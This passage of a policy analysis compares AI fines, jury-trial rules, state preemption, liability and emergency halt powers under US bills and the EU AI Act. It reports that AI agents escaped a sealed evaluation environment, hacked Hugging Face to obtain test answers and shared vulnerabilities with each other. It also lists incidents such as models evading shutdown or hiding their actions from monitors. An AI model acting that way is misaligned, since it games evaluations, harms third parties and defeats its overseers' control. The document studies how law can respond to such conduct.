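| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $375 million at a turnover of $50 billion |

Under California's SB 53, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Developers can be fined for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow their own frameworks. Some of the law's duties apply to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but amendments agreed with the governor cut both by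 90%.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the other two state laws. Unlike them, SB 315 requires audits, which can raise p, the chance of detection. If p doubles, the fine needed for deterrence halves.

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. At a turnover of $50 billion it is $1.5 billion, which falls short of the $4 billion in the example. A fine of that size would deter a $1 billion gain only if the chance of punishment were at least two in three. But the same maximum applies to small failings as well as large ones. A developer that fails to notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk, the nearest European equivalent to registration, could in principle face the full 3%, though the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

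American fines seem much better at enforcing duties when the public can see a breach. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and a developer that skips it has a 90% chance of being punished, because the public would notice the missing audit summary. To make skipping it unprofitable, the fine has to reach only about $5.6 million, which would take six days to accrue at the FRONTIER Act's rate. Fines of this size are probably enough to make developers register, publish and hire auditors, but they are a weak deterrent to a company that files every document on time and hides a bad test result.

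### Who may impose the fine

The European Commission can fine a developer directly, and a developer that disputes the fine has to challenge it in court. A US agency usually has less freedom to impose fines itself, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) requires a jury for securities-fraud penalties. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and its own judge had imposed a $300,000 penalty. The six justices in the majority reasoned that courts of law traditionally imposed payments meant to punish, and that the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. The ruling left standing *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers under workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent.

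Under this distinction, fines in the same AI statute could require different procedures. A developer facing a fine for publishing a misleading safety report could probably demand a jury, because the fine resembles one for fraud. A fine for filing a form late has no obvious common-law counterpart, so an agency might be able to impose it without a jury trial, though relying on *Atlas Roofing* for this would be risky with the current Court.

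The Supreme Court gave agencies another way to impose fines in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T and Verizon more than $100 million in total for how they handled customers' location data, and two appeals courts had disagreed about whether it could. The Court upheld the FCC's process by 8–1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

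The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's penalty orders because they don't compel payment. An agency may find a company liable and set a penalty without a jury, provided the company has to pay only after a fresh jury trial, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains. Justice Thomas dissented because the carriers had paid in the honest belief that the orders bound them. A company that knows the orders aren't binding can now decline to pay and wait to be sued. The Justice Department has five years to sue and may choose never to do so, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*.

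The FRONTIER Act avoids the dispute by requiring the government to go to court for every fine. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the developer broke the law and the judge would set the amount. This procedure should survive a Seventh Amendment challenge, but it lowers the chance that a violator is fined. Before a developer pays anything, someone must discover the violation, a busy or politically cautious attorney general must decide to sue, and a jury must agree. Congress could add an FCC-style order so that Commerce could at least publish a finding and a proposed fine within weeks. Customers and insurers would see the order even if the company refused to pay.

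### State laws under a federal scheme

Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors have in mind. States would lose their own fines along with these duties. In exchange, their attorneys general could sue for the higher federal fines unless the US Attorney General stepped in.

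The timing makes this a poor exchange at first. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the IVO duty would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. The ban on state laws has no such delay, so for the first year no state could enforce a framework requirement and no federal one would yet apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same complaint about assessors, because it expects that market to take years to develop. It also objects that the ban has no expiry date.

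The June draft would at least have restricted state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had died after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December, Keith reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its treatment of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

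Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would turn the ban into a minimum standard, or "floor preemption". The federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full text later.

The text will have to define "more protective", which is difficult. Illinois, for example, could have a stricter audit rule but a smaller fine than the federal law. A court might compare the two statutes as a whole or duty by duty, and the developer would want to know which before choosing an auditor. If the federal and state laws both survived, one false report could bring a federal fine and several state fines. That would improve deterrence, although at current levels the state fines would add only a few million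 dollars.

Technology companies, by contrast, want federal rules to override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules cost small companies most and may drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the three frontier laws affect only a handful of companies, most of them very rich. The cost to small business is therefore a weak reason for overriding those three.

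### When a fine becomes a price

Critics of fines say that a rich company will treat them as a cost of doing business. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. After six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have concluded that they were buying extra time.

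A small fine on a developer could have the same effect, particularly the $10,000 a day for not registering. But the day-care centres had no heavier sanction against parents who kept coming late. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can ask for an injunction as well as the fine, and a company can't pay to be excused from an injunction. New York's higher fine for later violations also makes repetition more expensive, if only slightly at these sums. An injunction works best against violations that are still going on. It comes too late if a developer has already released a model without the promised test and published its weights.

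Supporters of fines can also point out that customers and investors may punish a company too. The condition then becomes p × (F + R) ≥ G, where R is the value of the business it loses. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied American companies that the government had caught falsifying their accounts, and estimated that the damage to their reputations cost more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties together. But a 2005 study by Karpoff and other colleagues found that companies that committed environmental violations lost hardly anything beyond the legal costs. This is probably because investors stop trusting a company that has cheated investors, while the victims of pollution often do no business with the polluter. A developer that lied to its corporate customers about security might similarly lose many of them. But one that risked strangers' lives might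 not, at least until someone was harmed, so deterrence would depend more on the fine.

### Harm larger than any fine

A catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay. If a model helped someone cause $10 trillion in damage, a fine of a million dollars a day or 3% of turnover would be tiny compared with the harm. Critics conclude that fines are the wrong instrument for this kind of risk.

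This objection is weaker than it looks, because the government can fine a developer for breaking a rule even when nobody has been hurt. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a developer $10 million and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of that $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected fine only has to offset the $10 million saving to make the developer take the precaution. If the chance of punishment is one in four, a $40 million fine is enough, which is 40 days of fines at the FRONTIER Act's rate.

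The reply also fails when the gain is enormous. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of every competitor may value a few months' lead at tens of billions of dollars, and one that fears bankruptcy if it comes second has little reason to worry about a fine payable in three years. These are the companies a regulator would most want to deter. Fines also do not help when a developer has followed every rule and its model is still dangerous. The developer owes nothing, so the government needs a separate power to stop it.

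### Strict liability as the rival remedy

Some people would rather hold developers liable for harm than fine them for breaking rules. Under strict liability, a company must compensate the people it injures even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. This approach doesn't require anyone to write a safety standard in advance. The developer knows its model best, and it will spend money on safety as long as that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

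Anthony Aguirre proposed strict liability for systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against developing uncontrollable AI. Under his proposal, developers of systems that lacked one of these properties would get a safe harbour with more ordinary liability rules. This would give companies a reason to build narrower or more passive systems, whereas a fine for late paperwork would not.

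In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after an injury. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit altogether. For frontier AI, two tests favor liability and two favor regulation. Developers know more than regulators, and serious accidents have been rare. But a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, leaving others to bear the damage beyond its assets. The developer might also escape a lawsuit, because a victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the developer's model contributed to it, and the attacker may have used several models and deleted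 the records.

Compulsory insurance would help with the first of these difficulties. US nuclear plant operators must carry private cover and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for a single accident. An insurer with that much at stake would inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they were bad. But it would need to estimate the odds of an accident, and could have as little good evidence as a licensing judge.

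Congress could fine developers and still let injured people sue them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable state laws, so ordinary injury suits against developers should survive. But someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue an IVO, a licensed assessor, only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

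Under either remedy, a developer may pay too little for a near miss. If an AI agent escapes its developer's controls, breaks into another company and does little damage, the developer owes little under strict liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, it may owe nothing if it followed its framework and reported the escape within 72 hours. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one that no company could have paid for. A jury would then have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen, but the developer would still be solvent when it had to pay.

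## The case for emergency orders issued by an agency

Supporters of emergency orders want an official to be able to stop a dangerous model within hours, even if its developer has broken no rule. Their main reason is that AI agents can do a lot of damage while lawyers are still gathering evidence. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, counts tens of thousands of actions by the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

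Lieu also argues that the government already stops models and does it badly. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in response to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu calls this improvising with a "blunt trade instrument". Officials had no defined threshold for acting and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

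Zvi defends the emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 text on similar grounds. He argues that a president who believed a model was about to cause a disaster would hardly wait for Congress to pass a law. He dislikes states of emergency, but he would dislike it more if the government used the same power under another name.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would reserve emergency orders for imminent threats that existing safety standards do not cover, with prompt court review. At least one developer, Anthropic, has accepted that the government should be able to stop a release. In June it proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's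 later draft bill, a judge would decide whether to order a halt.

### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed version of this emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before its release. The power would cover every frontier developer, whatever its size.

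An order can be much narrower than a shutdown. It can apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer from testing a model's hacking abilities on any machine that can reach the internet, without restricting the rest of its business.

The warning may come from one of the bill's private assessors. An IVO that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The procedure then has five steps:

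1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary consults the department's Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk is too close for that.
2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the department serves it on the developer, and lasts at most 45 days. It must state the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. Congressional committees receive a copy within three days.
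3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information behind the order. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the result.
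5. **Renewal or rescission.** The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but needs a fresh finding on the current facts each time. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

A developer that asks for a hearing on day 10 should have a decision by day 40, which leaves the Secretary only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Without a renewal, a halt can last at most 135 days, and the Secretary cannot extend it by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

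The order also covers altered copies of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions, and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. But it would not stop someone who has already downloaded published weights and works independently of the developer.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, which is modest for the largest companies. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation would be roughly 7% of its daily revenue of about $137 million. An injunction would probably matter more. Once the Attorney General showed that someone had violated the order or was about to, a federal judge would have to order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

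### What counts as imminent

Critics doubt that anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would have test results and perhaps a few alarming incidents, but no record of similar disasters from which to estimate when one might happen.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this difficulty by defining imminent risk broadly, perhaps too broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so the harm itself may be years away. Under a literal reading, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon presents an imminent risk every day that people can use it. The word "imminent" then adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could halt nearly any model that poses a catastrophic risk. A judge might read the statute more narrowly, but this would remain uncertain until the first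 case.

US mine safety law has a better definition. A federal inspector can order miners out of a mine if there is an "imminent danger", meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. The inspector compares how soon the harm could come with how long the repair would take, and doesn't have to predict a date. For AI models, this test would cover an agent that is already attacking other companies' computers while its developer struggles to regain control. It would not cover a faulty safeguard that the developer can fix the same day, unless someone was about to exploit it.

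### Mistakes made under pressure

An official who acts within hours will have incomplete facts and will sometimes halt a harmless model. Supporters reply that waiting can also be a mistake, and a much more expensive one. Let C be the cost of a halt per day, d its length in days, H the harm from a disaster, and q the chance that the halt prevents it. On average the halt is worth its cost if

q × H > C × d.

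A complete 45-day halt would cost the developer with $50 billion in revenue about $6.2 billion in sales, which is a rough measure of the halt's cost to society. (The true figure is lower if customers can switch to a rival and higher if they can't.) The halt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of preventing a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage, so an official could reasonably order one on quite weak evidence.

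At the bottom of the bill's range, however, where the expected damage is $1 billion, a 45-day halt costs more than the disaster, even if the disaster is certain. A one-day halt would need about a 14% chance of preventing the disaster to be worth its cost.

This supports the two-stage design, in which a preliminary determination is enough for a short halt and a longer one requires a full finding. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider the losses a halt would cause, although elsewhere the bill requires IVOs to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A similar test in section 8 would push officials towards narrow, short orders when the threatened damage is near the threshold.

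### Forty-five days without a judge

A government could also misuse emergency orders to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos concede in their paper *Emergency Powers for Good* that executives have often used emergencies to get round normal legal process. After a critique in the Yale Journal on Regulation cited this concession, they replied in the same journal that their framework would operate only where courts actively review emergency measures, the measures have clear end dates and the procedures are transparent.

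Section 8 sets clear end dates, but court review starts late. Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. Until then, the developer can only go to a hearing run by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no judge decides whether it was lawful. The bill requires the department to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An official could therefore keep a company's new model off the market for more than six weeks around its launch and answer only to Congress.

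Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order normally stays in force during the case. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and either party can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there.

Supporters can also point to the protection that Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any other attempt. That would probably prevent a repeat of the June export controls if the government gave the same reason for them. An official who instead claimed to be keeping technology from foreign rivals might still succeed, unless a judge found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

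Congress could fix most of this by letting the Washington court review a provisional order within a week, while the order stays in force. The government could still stop a model within hours, and a dishonest order would last days instead of weeks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, the power to issue emergency orders. It first addresses the possibility that a company may be unable to carry out an order. Within 90 days, DHS would have to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

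DHS could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would need to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

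Only one kind of covered incident has to reach the bill's damage threshold. The others need not cause any harm. They include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control, where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This approach avoids the problem of proving that harm is imminent, because DHS only has to show what has already happened. But it also prevents DHS from acting on a warning. If a test showed that a newly released model could design a dangerous virus, but the model had not misbehaved or hurt anyone, DHS could not order anything. Lieu's op-ed describes a broader power than the text of his bill does, covering any model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

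Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is very slow for a power that officials are supposed to use within hours. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would suit that power better.

A company under an order could petition DHS within 48 hours. DHS would have five days to reply, and if it did not, the petition would count as refused. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its issue, without having to wait for a final order as it would under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill gives orders no expiry date, so a company that lost in court could remain under one indefinitely without DHS ever having to justify it again.

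The maximum fines are $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. DHS could impose these fines itself after a hearing, but a company might cite *SEC v. Jarkesy* to demand a jury trial before paying.

### Customers who depend on the model

An emergency order could hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger, such as patients in a hospital that uses the model to schedule surgery. The Kill Switch Act deals with this more carefully than the FRONTIER Act. It requires DHS, when writing its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the use of graduated measures. These could include slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The hospital might then use last year's model for a few weeks, but only if the developer has kept that version ready to run and it doesn't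 have the same fault.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt hospitals from an order, but would not require anyone to prepare a fallback. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 text instead provides compensation for innocent parties. Compensation paid afterward would not keep a hospital running, but having to pay for the disruption would give the government some reason to keep a halt short.

### Powers over the whole industry

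The two House bills allow action against one developer at a time. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 text goes much further. As Zvi reads it, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and halt all frontier development.

A general halt makes sense if the danger comes from a technique that several companies use. Stopping only the first company to run into trouble would let its rivals continue with the same technique and take its customers.

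In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Neil Chilson calls these powers "dictatorial". He objects that the agency's head could close the frontier industry for six months without the president's approval, and that after an emergency declaration the agency could destroy hardware and post guards at buildings. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, disputes the six-month figure, saying the powers lapse after two months unless the president approves.

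Even two months is a long time for one official to halt an industry. The FRONTIER Act allows only 45 days for a single model, and an industry-wide halt would do far more harm because customers could not switch to a rival. By the reasoning above, such a halt should require stronger evidence than an order against one company, and the president's approval within days.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

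Article 93 allows the European Commission to "request" that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks the 3% fine under Article 101. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

Article 93 has no casualty threshold. The Commission can demand measures against a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. Before demanding measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. This process would suit a problem that develops over months. The article sets no timetable for an emergency and no end date for a restriction. Its strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market,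 so the Commission probably could not use them to stop a training run or a model that a company uses only internally.

### Would either bill have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during what the company called an internal evaluation. The evaluation prompted them to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was still unreleased. According to Lieu, the agents escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test answers, sharing vulnerabilities with each other.

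Neither bill could have stopped the intrusion in its first hours. Hugging Face announced the attack several days before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and until then officials would not have known which company to send an order to.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so it would not have mattered that one model was unreleased. The agents' conduct also qualifies on two grounds, either of which is enough. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control.

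The casualty threshold is harder to meet. There were no reports that the intrusion killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. But the bill requires only a foreseeable and material risk of such harm. The Secretary could have argued that agents able to escape a test and breach a technology company might next breach a hospital network or a payment system. OpenAI would have replied that a break-in at a software platform is weak evidence of a threat to more than 50 lives.

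The Secretary could probably have defended a narrow provisional order in late July, such as one suspending further hacking tests of those models until OpenAI had isolated them better. A final order would have been harder to defend. OpenAI said it was strengthening the protections around its training and evaluations, and if those protections worked, the Secretary would have had to lift the order.

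The Kill Switch Act has a lower damage threshold, and the incident would not have had to meet it, since the escape looks like a loss of control. The main obstacle to using the Act is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could say that the whole episode took place during a test. DHS could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sealed environment, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The text gives some support to both positions. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing".

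Under the bill, DHS could act on an incident involving an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, but in the text that condition applies to the company. OpenAI could meet that condition through its other products. A system is covered if it passes the bill's $100 million computing test, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

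Even so, the revenue test is ambiguous. It requires $500 million in revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, GPT-5.6 Sol would not meet the test, because OpenAI launched it in June 2026 and it earned nothing in 2025. The law would not cover any new model until at least the January after its launch. If it means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI easily meets the test. The second reading makes much more sense, but Congress should make it explicit in the law.

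Lieu has cited the Hugging Face case to promote his bill, but the bill may well not cover it. This is probably because the text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. As a simple fix, the exclusion for testing should end once a system enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. Congress would have to make that change itself, because the bill lets DHS update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology but not of a covered incident.

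## The case against an agency halt power: courts, existing law and voluntary commitments

Both House bills would let an official stop a model before any judge has seen the evidence. Some critics accept that the government must be able to stop a model but want a judge to make the decision. Others think the president's existing powers, combined with developers' voluntary commitments, are enough.

### Anthropic's draft bill

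Anthropic's draft takes the first approach. The company had been showing it privately to members of Congress before Politico reported on it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A halt would normally begin with an outside assessor:

1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.
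2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. If Commerce agrees that the risk exists, it can ask a judge of the federal District Court in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge grants or refuses the request.

"Enumerated" means that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. The risk must also be foreseeable and imminent, and meet the usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

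The 72-hour deadline starts only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator that found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to Commerce themselves, which might reveal some dangers sooner.

The draft is a legal version of a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would not cover a start-up that trained a dangerous model before reaching either figure, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers every frontier developer.

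The main argument for going to a judge first is that judges are independent of the president. The president can dismiss a commerce secretary who declines to act against a company, but cannot dismiss a federal judge. A judge also has to hear the developer before imposing anything longer than a brief emergency order.

American courts can act quickly when the government claims that a disaster is possible, which weakens the objection that relying on them would cause delay. In March 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, even though courts are extremely reluctant to block publication. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar material. A judge who cannot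 check the physics may well defer to officials who say they can, so requiring a court order could protect developers less than they hope.

### A threshold written by a company it would bind

The News International reports that critics object to Anthropic drafting a law that would regulate it, and to the very high bar the draft sets for regulation. Anthropic replied that the draft follows its published framework and that the policies are "sensible". This shows that the company has been consistent, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest.

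Anthropic can defend its numbers more easily, since it did not invent them and both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same ones. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, so a high figure there only reduces companies' paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, the same figure limits when the government may step in, so the government could not use this power against a model likely to help criminals kill 30 people.

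The requirement that harm be imminent narrows the power further. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but defines it so broadly that a present risk of a distant catastrophe may qualify. If a judge gave the word its ordinary meaning, Commerce would have to show that the harm was close. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

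The draft lists fewer dangers than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in June, when he called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The fourth was automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. There is a reasonable case for testing for this capability without making it a ground for a halt, since automated research does not injure anyone by itself. It is harder to see why the draft covers biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

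The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds this inconsistent with the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are compatible if the draft counts as a strong law, which its critics dispute.

### The Senate negotiations

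Three senators have discussed a bill that would involve the courts at a later stage. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms, based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

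Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays available until the government wins in court, whereas under the senators' plan, as reported, the government could block the model first and the company would have to sue. Delay would then hurt the developer, which could give it a strong reason to settle even a case it expected to win.

The duty of care would also let officials question a developer before a crisis. The senators debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

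On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the election without a bipartisan agreement.

The senators had published no text when the terms leaked. Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the Senate as a result of the election. He said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Democrats may want a stronger bill than the one he was negotiating, but they will need some Republican votes to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster.

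### A strong president and a voluntary accord

President Trump rejects the idea that Congress must create new safeguards. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). In effect, he was asking the country to rely on a president's existing powers and on his judgement in using them.

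On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report on the signing describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

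A voluntary accord is much quicker to reach than a statute is to pass, and it can cover precautions that nobody yet knows how to write into law. But a company can stop complying when compliance hurts its business, which is likely to happen when a rival is about to release a better model. The accord itself gives the government no power to halt a model.

Existing law could give such promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceptive practices if the company makes a material claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It could sue a signatory that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned, but a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not have deceived anyone.

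### What existing law would allow

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is the fullest survey of the president's options. The memorandum, written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, concludes that the government could not track and license frontier AI without new legislation, although several existing statutes could authorize part of that oversight.

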